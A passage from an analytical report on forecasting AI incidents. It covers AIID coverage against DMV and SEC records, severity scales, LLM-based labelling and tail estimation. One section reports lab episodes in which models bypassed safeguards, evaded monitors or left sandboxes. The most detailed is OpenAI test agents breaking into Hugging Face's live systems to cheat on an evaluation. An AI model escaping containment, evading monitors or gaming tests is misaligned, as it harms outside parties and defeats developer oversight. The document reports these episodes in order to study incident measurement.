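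The clearest failure concerns Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023 one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended operations. Its collisions in the DMV file dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. AIID's average count was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the surge of press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but a forecaster relying on AIID would have had no sign of the largest change in Californian robotaxi traffic in years. An algorithm for detecting abrupt shifts found five in the DMV series and three in AIID, and only two coincided.

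### A discrepancy in the dates

Abraham and colleagues say that the shared period runs from January 2019 to February 2025 and lasts 85 months, but those dates span 74 months. The calculations evidently used 85, since 15.3% is 13 out of 85 and no whole number of months out of 74 gives that figure. A period of 85 months would fit a start in February 2018 or an end in January 2026. The later end would be eleven months after the AIID series stops, so some of AIID's "empty" months would be months without data. Another sign that the stated dates are wrong is that the DMV's monthly range begins at 0, yet the paper says every month from January 2019 had at least one collision.

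The conclusion about the correlation is the same with 74 months or 85, because a correlation of 0.123 has a 95% range of about −0.1 to 0.34 in both cases. The kappa could change, but recalculating it requires the monthly data.

### The rate per mile

Researchers can also use the DMV's mileage figures to calculate incidents per mile. Between December 2020 and November 2024, test cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and AIID added 39 self-driving incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues therefore suggest that increased driving, rather than increased danger, explains the number of incidents.

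The data are too thin for that. The p-value of the decline is 0.274, so if the true rate had been constant, chance would have produced a slope at least this steep 27% of the time. The raw counts were nearly flat over the same four years, so there was little growth to explain. Also, the miles were driven in California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

### Could experts do better?

In the abstract of the conference version, Abraham and colleagues claim that expert reading of the AIID data "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". They set aside Tesla's cars, which human drivers supervise, focused on California, and read the reports for signs that a company had started or stopped driving there. They found three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash with several injuries in June 2022, and a Cruise car dragging a pedestrian in October 2023.

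The idea is reasonable, since a reader who knows that Cruise has taken its cars off the road will not mistake a burst of articles about the withdrawal for a burst of crashes. But the evidence for it is weak. The paper describes no independent panel, and the authors did the reading themselves. They did it in 2026, when anyone who followed the industry knew that Cruise had expanded quickly and then collapsed, and they could see the DMV series. The expert reading also matches the DMV data only loosely. The algorithm's nearest shifts in that data fall in December 2021, six months before the Cruise crash, and August 2023, two months before the dragging. The expert reading did not pick out the shift of April 2020, when the pandemic interrupted testing.

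It also assumed that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in mileage drive the number of incidents. Abraham and colleagues concede that their reading therefore identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. The assumption rules out a software update that makes the cars more dangerous, which is the case a regulator would most want to hear about.

A fair test would give independent readers the reports one month at a time, with later months hidden, and have them mark each turning point before seeing any DMV data. A second group would read the same reports without company names. If the first group did much better, the difference would be due to their knowledge of the industry.

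### What companies disclose to investors

Companies know of incidents that the press does not, and US-listed companies must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether incidents in AIID appear in these reports. They took the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from a July 2026 copy of the database and could link 307 of them to 21 listed companies. For each of these incidents, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the following twelve months.

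Only 4 of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, were identifiable in the filings. For 3 more, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or official proceeding without clearly describing the event. For 278, the filings contained only general language about risks of the same kind, and for 22 they contained nothing relevant. To check their search, the researchers read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents that had seemed to be missing, and found no disclosure they had overlooked. The incidents that were disclosed to investors mostly had large financial effects or formal legal consequences. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from Cruise. Severity alone did not ensure disclosure, since only 2 of 42 incidents that the researchers rated severe appeared in any form.

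Companies must tell investors what matters to investors, and a wrongful arrest or a defamatory chatbot answer may not affect the accounts of a company as large as Alphabet, so 4 in 307 is not the share of incidents that companies admit to. Nor does it measure what AIID lacks, because the study began with AIID and could not find an incident that AIID had missed. To measure that, someone would have to start from company filings and check which of their AI incidents AIID holds. If the filings described 20 AI incidents and AIID held 15 of them, its coverage of that kind of incident would be around 75%. Because companies disclose so few incidents, such a search would probably find few cases, nearly all of them expensive.

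### Tens of thousands of episodes at the laboratories

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That is more than ten times the total number of incidents in AIID.

The two numbers count different things. The laboratory incidents were occasions when a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a safeguard, trying to avoid a monitor or leaving a sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. Failed attempts also counted. Some incidents happened in real use and others in tests, including tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the company. A few had outside victims. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users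 and broke into an Australian government website.

Companies run so many tests that large totals are to be expected. In one experiment, where the task was impossible without escaping the sandbox, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 similar runs would produce 3,000 attempts. The total therefore depends as much on how often the companies test as on how the models behave, and it would be useful to a forecaster only if the companies also published the number of runs and the conditions.

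These episodes could still be valuable because they are the closest thing AI has to a dense record of small events, and companies log them whether or not journalists report them. Outsiders currently have only a rough total from anonymous sources, with no dates and no agreed definition of what counts.

### The Hugging Face breach

One of the episodes became public, and it shows each step by which an event becomes a database entry. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, the models found a flaw in the server that supplied software to their sandbox, and went on to reach the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on the test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after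 its own cybersecurity incidents*).

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing, the broadcaster KQED reported. Hugging Face was also the first to publish, in a blog post of 16 July that described "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune (2026). If the victim had missed the attack because of weaker security, or kept quiet to protect its reputation, the public record would have depended on OpenAI to disclose the attack.

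Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded the breach as one incident, under which they had gathered 12 reports, although hundreds of agents had taken part. They listed Anthropic's comparable failures separately, with one entry for a Claude model that scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into a real company's application, and another for a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Both choices are defensible, but a forecaster who counts incidents would conclude that Anthropic's tests had gone wrong more often than OpenAI's, when the difference may come from how each company's failures divided into separate stories.

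The breach did not have to enter California's official record. The state said it fell below the reporting threshold of SB 53, its law on frontier AI, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

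The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than a billion dollars of damage.

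The remaining category, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Only this category could apply to the Hugging Face breach, because nobody was hurt. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox, so it is debatable whether the test was "designed to elicit" what they did. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable.

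In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach, alleging that poor safeguards led to it, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). An event can therefore be serious enough for a state to sue over and still fall outside that state's incident statistics. OpenAI has asked California to extend the law to require developers to monitor new models for break-ins during training and testing.

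### What mandatory reporting will add

LawAI notes that New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. An earlier version of the New York law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act covers the reporting of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In July 2025, the European Commission published a separate, voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their own duty to report serious incidents.

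| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | The same four kinds | 72 hours | A yearly report from a new state office |
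| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | No duty to publish the reports |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | No duty to publish the reports |

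The European code fits the Hugging Face breach best, because it explicitly covers cyberattacks and does not require an injury. It is less certain that the code applies to a model the developer had not yet released.

These laws should remove two of the four filters. A developer who discovers a reportable incident must report it even if no journalist or volunteer takes an interest. Developers can still fail to notice incidents promptly, as OpenAI's late discovery shows, and someone still has to decide what counts as one incident. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but add that California must still ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

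High reporting thresholds limit what forecasters can learn from the reports. If AI catastrophes of the size named in SB 53 happen once every 20 years on average, there is a 78% chance of no such report in the first five years, compared with 95% if they happen once a century. Five years without a report would therefore hardly help a forecaster tell which rate is right. Reports of less severe events would help much more, but the American laws exempt nearly all such events.

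California's statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires officials to restrict reports on a developer's internal use of its models to staff with a specific need to know. If the public sees only anonymised totals, nobody outside government can match the official reports with AIID's entries. Researchers then could not remove duplicates or make the same comparison for chatbots and agents that Abraham and colleagues made for cars.

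The new reports will also make earlier and later counts hard to compare. If databases add official reports to the incidents they take from the press, their counts may jump in 2027 even if incidents become no more frequent, just as an earthquake catalogue grows when a region gets new instruments. A forecaster should start a separate series on the date each law takes effect.

### Where a completeness threshold is possible

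A completeness threshold, the severity above which a database contains practically every case, depends on larger events being easier to detect. This is true of earthquakes, because a stronger shock reaches more instruments, but often not of AI incidents. A program that underpays thousands of pensioners can run for years before anyone checks its calculations, whereas a forged video of a film star is news within hours. No such threshold is known for discrimination, wrongful refusals or most fraud, so the databases' counts of these incidents are useful as minimums.

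Collisions of self-driving test cars in California are at the other extreme. Companies must report all of them, so the threshold is close to zero damage. This threshold applies to the DMV file but not to AIID, and only to collisions. For example, the file doesn't include a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it.

AIID may include nearly all deaths that involve a visible machine, such as a car or an industrial robot, in countries with a free press and competent accident investigators. It includes the fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. Nobody has measured this coverage, though comparing AIID with official records of road and workplace deaths would be straightforward. When someone dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the authorities record the death just as reliably, but they learn of the chatbot's role only if a relative or an investigator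 reads the messages. "Every death" is therefore a plausible threshold for robots and cars but not for chatbots.

The reporting laws may create a threshold at bodily injury for models that escape their developers' control. Very few events have crossed that threshold so far, and a record that is complete above such a threshold can still be empty.

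## Measuring the severity of an AI incident

Seismologists can look for a completeness threshold because every earthquake in the catalogue has a magnitude. Magnitude is logarithmic, so each unit multiplies the seismic moment by the same factor. AI incidents have severity levels instead, which only rank them. An incident at level 4 did more harm than one at level 3, but it may have done twice as much or a thousand times as much.

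### Harm done and harm narrowly avoided

In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, drew up a severity scale for the AI Incident Database (AIID). Two annotators independently classified each of about 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* gives the definitions:

- Negligible: minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied.
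- Minor: limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties.
- Moderate: people injured but not killed, or a material effect on finances, property, politics or civil liberties.
- Severe: a small number of people gravely injured or killed, or significant disruption across a region or country.
- Critical: many people killed, or serious disruption at a national or global scale.

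The definition of every severity level from "minor" upwards also includes harm that nearly occurred. An incident is therefore severe whether a robotaxi kills a pedestrian or stops just short of one. To rate the second case, an annotator has to guess what would have happened if the car had braked later. The number of severe incidents depends partly on such guesses, and a forecaster cannot convert it into a number of deaths.

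The annotators rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and could not rate 16. They also recorded whether harm had occurred, which should let a forecaster exclude near misses, but they classified 41 incidents as actual harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. They recorded a death in eight incidents. A death should make an incident at least severe, but only six incidents were rated severe and at most one could have been rated critical, so at least one fatal incident was rated too low or not rated.

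CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) distinguishes a harm event, in which harm definitely occurred, from a harm issue, in which it could have. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits someone, that is an event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is an issue but not a near miss. Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future work, noting that research on how to measure it was ongoing, particularly for harms that nobody can observe directly.

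### Five levels in thirteen categories

The most widely available ratings now come from the AI Incident Tracker. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Ten of the categories derive from CSET's work. The Initiative added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Every incident gets a rating in every category, so a deepfake that cost nobody any money receives a 1 for financial harm. A rating of 1 can therefore mean either a small loss or no reported loss.

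MIT FutureTech, a research group at the same university, published numerical criteria for the ten older categories when it surveyed experts about future AI risks. It credits the criteria to CSET and to Simon Mylius, who built the tracker's original labelling tool. The tracker's own criteria may differ in detail.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
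| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global loss of privacy |

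("Casualties" at level 3 must mean deaths, because injuries without deaths belong to level 2.)

Two of the tracker's ratings for physical harm fit these criteria. It gives a 2 to the incident in which a warehouse robot put 24 workers in hospital. It gives a 4 to a 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew, evidently the Boeing 737 MAX crash that killed 189 people.

The levels differ greatly in width. Level 3 for physical harm runs from one death to 99, a factor of about a hundred, while level 4 runs from 100 to a million, a factor of ten thousand. A crash that kills one person therefore gets the same level as one that kills 90. In the financial column, losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level.

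### How a language model assigns the levels

A language model, rather than a person, rates most of these incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a version of the tool in which Claude Sonnet handles each incident in two steps. First it reads all the reports, summarises them and lists the harms by category. Then, in a separate request, it rates the severity of each listed harm. For this second step it receives only the structured list, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original articles led it to wrong ratings. The tool also stores a short justification for every decision so that a person can trace errors.

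This arrangement should make the ratings less sensitive to an indignant headline, but it can't supply facts that the journalists left out. If the only article about a fraud doesn't give an amount, the model has to infer one or leave the harm at level 1.

Mylius informally spot-checked the output against human judgement. He estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from the one a human would give, and that some were much further off. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on wording, such as civil rights, than in those that use numbers.

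The *Harm Taxonomy* says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence is still "forthcoming". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* notes that no systematic validation study has been completed yet. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) does report a pilot study. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on ten incidents and rated them in the ten older categories, which gave 100 pairs of severity ratings. They then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus ratings, which the researchers compared with the ratings of eight language models.

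The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of one level counts as 1, of two levels as 4 and of three levels as 9. It equals

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The two reviewers' severity ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.31, which means their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance alone would have produced. The kappa may be low partly because most ratings are 1. Two people who agree on 90 easy ratings can still have a low kappa if they disagree about the other ten, which are the ratings a forecaster needs.

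Several models matched or beat 0.31 without any change to their instructions. That is a low bar, and the comparison also favours the models. The researchers compared each model's ratings with the reviewers' consensus, but compared each reviewer's ratings with the other reviewer's ratings from before they discussed them. Discussion had removed some of the reviewers' individual errors from the consensus, so a model no more accurate than one reviewer would usually score higher. The researchers also picked the ten incidents to cover seven areas of risk, so the sample can contain very few severe cases of any one kind.

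Humans and models agree more on narrower questions. Mengesha and colleagues had people and a model decide whether an incident matched a precisely worded question, such as one about injuries from self-driving cars. The average kappa between two humans was 0.56 on that topic and 0.68 on chatbots, while between a human and the model it was 0.69 and 0.81. Each average covers only three to six pairs, and one perfect score may have come from a rater who had seen the model's answers, so this is weak evidence that the model agrees with people more than they agree with each other. These kappas are also unweighted, so they are not directly comparable with the one for severity. Still, deciding whether anyone was injured takes less judgement than deciding whether the harm was minor or substantial.

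The Initiative plans to relabel the whole database with a newer model. That is better than switching models halfway, which would create a break in the series. But forecasters could no longer test forecasts they had published based on the old labels, unless someone kept labeling new incidents with the old model.

### The observed counts

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026. The data covered 1,498 incidents, each rated in ten categories for direct, indirect and inferred harm, for a total of 44,940 ratings. Some ratings were 0, which the researchers took to mean that no severity had been recorded. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and only 10 were rated 5.

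They do not give the counts for levels 2 to 4, but they give a score for each category from which one can recover the average rating. The score is the area under a curve that plots the levels, as equal steps from 0 to 1, against the cumulative share of incidents. Incidents at level k contribute a strip with an average height of (k + 0.5)/6, so

score = (average rating + 0.5) / 6

| Direct harm | Score | Average rating |
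|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1.65 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 1.40 |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 1.34 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 1.14 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 1.00 |

The score's formula assumes equal distances between levels, since moving an incident from 1 to 2 adds as much as moving one from 4 to 5. Giudici and colleagues nevertheless present the score as a way to avoid artificial distances.

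Their main index has a different problem. It is a multidimensional version of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality, and it is high whenever nearly all incidents share one of the five levels, whichever level that is. Environmental harm scores highest, at 0.461 out of a maximum of 0.462, because practically every incident is at level 1. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* lists only one incident with direct environmental damage above negligible. If all 1,498 incidents had been environmental catastrophes, the index would have been just as high. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity, yet they suggest that the categories with the highest values, which are those where the tracker records the least direct harm, may deserve closer attention when regulators set priorities.

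### A slope that depends on the ruler

One can estimate a slope from the average rating alone, the way seismologists estimate b. For direct financial harm, the 1,498 ratings add up to 2,004. Of these incidents, 1,166 are at level 1, and most of those probably involved no loss. If hardly any incidents were rated 0, excluding level 1 leaves 332 incidents with ratings that total 838. Their average is 2.52, which is 0.52 of a level above the new threshold of 2. The exact formula for rounded magnitudes gives a b-value of 0.46 if one level corresponds to one unit of magnitude.

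The data show that about a third of the incidents at or above one severity level also reach the next, but not how much harm each level adds. How fast incidents become rarer as harm grows depends on that amount. The same counts give b = 0.93, close to the value for earthquakes, if each level adds half a unit of magnitude, but b = 0.23 if each level adds two.

Suppose the levels follow the dollar criteria in the table, so that level 2 begins at $10,000 and level 5 at $100 billion. Over those seven factors of ten, the number of incidents falls from 332 to 10. Each tenfold increase in the loss would make incidents only 1.65 times rarer, whereas a tenfold increase in energy makes earthquakes 4.6 times rarer. If the trend for incidents continued for two more factors of ten, about four of those already in the database would have cost $10 trillion or more.

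That is absurd, because world output is only a little more than $100 trillion a year and people would have noticed losses that large. Even the ten incidents at level 5 are hard to believe if level 5 means a loss of at least $100 billion. The impacts that Zillow and General Motors reported to investors would put those two cases only at level 4. A few of the ten may be falls in share prices. Alphabet's market value dropped by about $100 billion in a day in February 2023, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. For the rest, either the tracker uses lower dollar thresholds than the expert survey, or the model has rated some incidents too high. The problem would be hard to spot without dollar amounts, because ten "catastrophic" incidents look reasonable beside 1,166 "negligible" ones.

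The choice of distances matters even more for deaths, because the levels differ so much in width. Suppose a ten-year catalogue lists 40 incidents that killed at least one person (level 3 or above), two of which killed at least 100 (level 4). How often should we expect an incident that kills more than a million people (level 5)?

- If all levels are equal steps, incidents become 20 times rarer from level 3 to level 4 and another 20 times rarer from level 4 to level 5. The expected number is 2/20 = 0.1 in ten years, or one a century.
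- If the forecaster uses deaths, incidents become 20 times rarer when the death toll rises a hundredfold, from 1 to 100. From 100 to a million, it rises a hundredfold twice, so they become 20 × 20 = 400 times rarer. The expected number is 2/400 = 0.005 in ten years, or one every 2,000 years.

The second calculation is better because its steps have a meaning, but it still extrapolates from two incidents over a factor of ten thousand. Two totals are not enough to tell whether the slope stays the same that far.

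To forecast only the number of incidents at level 4 or above next year, a forecaster can count past ones and ignore the distances between severity levels, provided the labels keep their meaning. Even then, the mix of severities may be changing. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of toxic and malicious content incidents rated negligible has fallen every year for seven years. The content may have become worse, or editors may have become less interested in trivial cases.

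Forecasting incidents above the observed severity levels requires a database that records amounts of harm. CSET's classification already had a field for financial cost, and Hoffmann and Frase suggest recording how many people were injured and how much money was lost. An analyst can convert these amounts into levels later, but can't recover the number of deaths from a level of 3.

### Death, fraud and lost rights on one scale

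The tracker can sort incidents by their highest rating in any category, which gives each incident one severity number. This treats a 4 for privacy as equal to a 4 for physical harm. Under the published criteria, a leak of identifiable data on 1.1 million people counts as being as severe as an air crash that kills 189. Large leaks could easily outnumber such crashes, and the slope for "severe incidents" would then mostly describe leaks. Mylius explicitly makes no claim that levels are equivalent across categories.

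Some frameworks treat severity levels as comparable across categories of harm. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), an incident calls for an international response if it reaches level 4 or 5 in any category. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that placing deaths, distress and the manipulation of elections on a shared scale requires value judgements, and that thresholds favour harms that are easy to quantify, such as casualties and property damage.

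One could convert every harm into money, as regulators do when they value a prevented death. At $10 million per death, a figure in the range that American agencies use, 99 deaths equal $990 million. That is level 4 in the financial column, but 99 deaths is level 3 in the physical column, so the present levels are inconsistent even for the two easiest harms to compare. A wrongful arrest or a forged nude photograph is harder to value, because the compensation a court awards depends on the country and the lawyer as well as the harm.

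Separate curves for each type of harm are the sounder choice. Deaths, dollars and the number of people whose data leaked can each be plotted on a logarithmic axis, with their own threshold and slope. They are also mostly what Hoffmann and Frase call tangible harms, which outsiders can observe and verify, so annotators should agree on them more often. For discrimination or loss of rights, a forecaster can count the incidents that meet a written definition but has no basis for estimating a slope. Using separate curves leaves fewer incidents to fit each one. An incident can also appear on several curves, as a fatal crash that bankrupts the carmaker would, so adding the curves together would count it more than once.

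Even a measured amount depends on where one incident ends and the next begins. Forty scams that each take $50,000 are forty incidents at level 2 if editors record them separately, or one $2 million incident at level 3 if editors combine them into one entry. Gomez and colleagues propose adding up the harm from incidents with a common cause if they occur within 30 to 90 days of one another, depending on the kind of cause. This makes sense for deciding when governments should step in, but it changes both the number of incidents and their sizes, so a forecast and its test have to use the same grouping rule.

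Some harms don't divide naturally into separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten cases, one of which was OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That case had no single triggering event. The tracker's scale rates individual incidents and leaves out harms that build up across many of them, such as lost jobs, so its severity counts will miss these harms however accurate the labels become.

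### Few incidents at the top

The highest severity levels matter most to insurers and emergency planners, and they contain the fewest incidents. In the invented catalogue of deaths, suppose a reviewer finds that one of the two largest incidents killed 95 people instead of 100. The catalogue still has 40 fatal incidents, but only one of them now has at least 100 deaths. This correction of five deaths reduces the number of incidents expected to kill more than a million people in ten years by a factor of eight, from 0.005 to 0.0006, or from one every 2,000 years to one every 16,000.

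Labelling errors also inflate the counts at the highest severity levels on average. Suppose 100 incidents belong at level 4 and 10 at level 5, and the model mislabels 5% of the incidents at each level as the other. On average, it moves five incidents up and half an incident down, so the recorded count at level 5 is 14.5, which is 45% too high.

Even if all ten ratings of 5 for direct financial harm were correct, the underlying expected number could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 because of chance. More accurate ratings would not narrow that range, but they would remove the additional error from incorrect ratings. Two people could read every report on the ten incidents in a day or two and write down the actual losses. They should also check a sample from levels 3 and 4, since incidents rated too low would not appear at level 5.

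## Whether human-made harms and AI errors follow the same pattern

Seismologists can estimate the rate of large earthquakes from small ones because earthquake energies follow a power law over a wide range of sizes. AI incidents may not follow a power law, and too few severe cases are on record to show whether they do. Terrorist attacks, data breaches and nuclear accidents have longer records and, like AI incidents, arise from human decisions and failing technology. A recent study has also looked for a power law in language models' wrong answers.

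### How to test for a heavy tail

A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, but other distributions can look straight too. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, plotted 100 artificial values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight. Least squares is as unreliable here as it is for b. A least-squares line through the histogram of 10,000 values with a true exponent of 2.5 gave an estimate of 1.39.

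Clauset and colleagues recommend a different procedure. The analyst first chooses a lower cut-off, the size above which the power law is supposed to hold. This is not the completeness threshold, since a record can contain every small event and still follow another law at small sizes. For each possible cut-off, the analyst fits an exponent α such that

share of events of size x or more = (x / cut-off)^(−(α − 1))

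and keeps the cut-off at which the fitted curve stays closest to the data. The formula for α is Aki's formula for b in another notation, because a magnitude is the logarithm of a size. About 50 events above the cut-off are enough for a usable exponent, but in their tests it took about 1,000 to locate the cut-off well.

Next, the analyst checks whether a power law is plausible. A computer generates a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted law, and the analyst fits a new power law to each. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if no more than one in ten of these sets fits as badly as the real data. Small samples pass this test too easily. With only 100 values, samples drawn from lognormal and exponential distributions typically passed too. The analyst therefore compares how probable the data are under the power law and under each rival distribution, and checks whether the difference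 is larger than chance would produce.

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen passed the plausibility test, but a power law fitted clearly better than every alternative for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. Wars, blackouts and terrorist attacks passed, though a lognormal fitted them about as well. Californian earthquakes failed, and fitted only when the curve could bend downwards at the largest sizes, as expected if earthquakes have a maximum size.

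When two curves both fit the data well, it matters a great deal to a forecaster which one is right, though for many other purposes it doesn't, because the curves can differ enormously beyond the range of the data.

### Deaths from terrorism

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, by the count that Clauset and Woodard (2013) use. The next deadliest attack in their data, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500. Their paper, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asks whether an attack as large as 9/11 was a freak event or was reasonably likely given the record of smaller attacks.

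Their database lists 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, of which 994 killed at least ten people. Above that cut-off, α is about 2.4, so attacks that kill ten times as many people are about 25 times rarer. The simplest version of the estimate is short:

expected number of 9/11-sized attacks = 994 × (2,749/10)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.38

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−0.38) ≈ 32%

To allow for uncertainty in the exponent, Clauset and Woodard removed 9/11 from the data, drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks (each as large as the original, with repeats allowed) and fitted each sample separately. The average estimated chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11 was 30%, with a 90% range of 20% to 41%. When they also estimated the cut-off separately for each sample, the average rose to 35% and the range widened to 18% to 67%. They concluded that 9/11 was not an outlier.

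The journal published six discussions of the paper, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Several contributors objected to the cut-off. Reich and Porter (2013) raised the cut-off and fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, whose extra parameter allows the tail to be heavy, exponential or bounded.

| Tail model | Attacks used in the fit | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 |
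|---|---|---|
| Power law (Clauset and Woodard) | 10 or more deaths | 30% |
| Stretched exponential (Clauset and Woodard) | 10 or more deaths | 19% |
| Lognormal (Clauset and Woodard) | 10 or more deaths | 11% |
| Generalised Pareto (Reich and Porter) | More than 10 deaths | 9% |
| Generalised Pareto (Reich and Porter) | More than 50 deaths | 1% |
| Generalised Pareto (Reich and Porter) | More than 100 deaths | Close to 0 |

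Reich and Porter defend the higher cut-offs by analogy with rainfall. In the southern United States, thunderstorms bring most of the heavy rain but tropical storms bring the extremes, so thunderstorm records are of little use for predicting the worst floods. Similarly, they doubt that all 853 attacks with more than ten deaths are comparable to 9/11.

Their lowest estimate uses only the 33 attacks other than 9/11 that killed more than 100 people, and removing the largest event from so small a sample makes the tail look thinner than removing it from a sample of 853 would. In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard warn that flexible curves can fit noise when a high cut-off leaves few events. They also prefer the power law because it is the only one of these tails with published explanations of how terrorism could produce it. This argument is weaker, since they concede that nobody knows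 which explanation, if any, is correct.

Mohler (2013) examined bombings, which Clauset and Woodard had found to be the type of attack most likely to reach the size of 9/11, with a chance of 37%. The fitted line missed the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings. A line that bends at 80 deaths fitted better and lowered the chance to about 4%. Mohler also calculated that, under a power law with α at 2.4, there is a 1% chance that the deadliest attack in such a record kills 37,000 people or more, which is hard to see happening with knives or guns. Another discussion proposes a power law that tapers off exponentially at the top, much like the one seismologists use for the largest earthquakes.

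The stated ranges may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran Clauset and Woodard's program on artificial data for which they knew the true chance. The 90% ranges contained it about 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

Clauset and Woodard also made a forecast for 2012 to 2021. If deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, the chance of another 9/11-sized attack was between 19% and 46%, depending on the tail model. With 400 attacks a year it was 4% to 12%, and with 10,000 it was 64% to 94%. The number of attacks therefore mattered at least as much as the shape of the tail. No attack of that size followed, but this is weak evidence against any of the models, because even a 46% chance leaves a 54% chance of none. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) still calls 9/11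 an outlier in a series of daily deaths from 1968 to 2009, but this describes a graph and is not the result of a test.

### Data breaches and nuclear accidents

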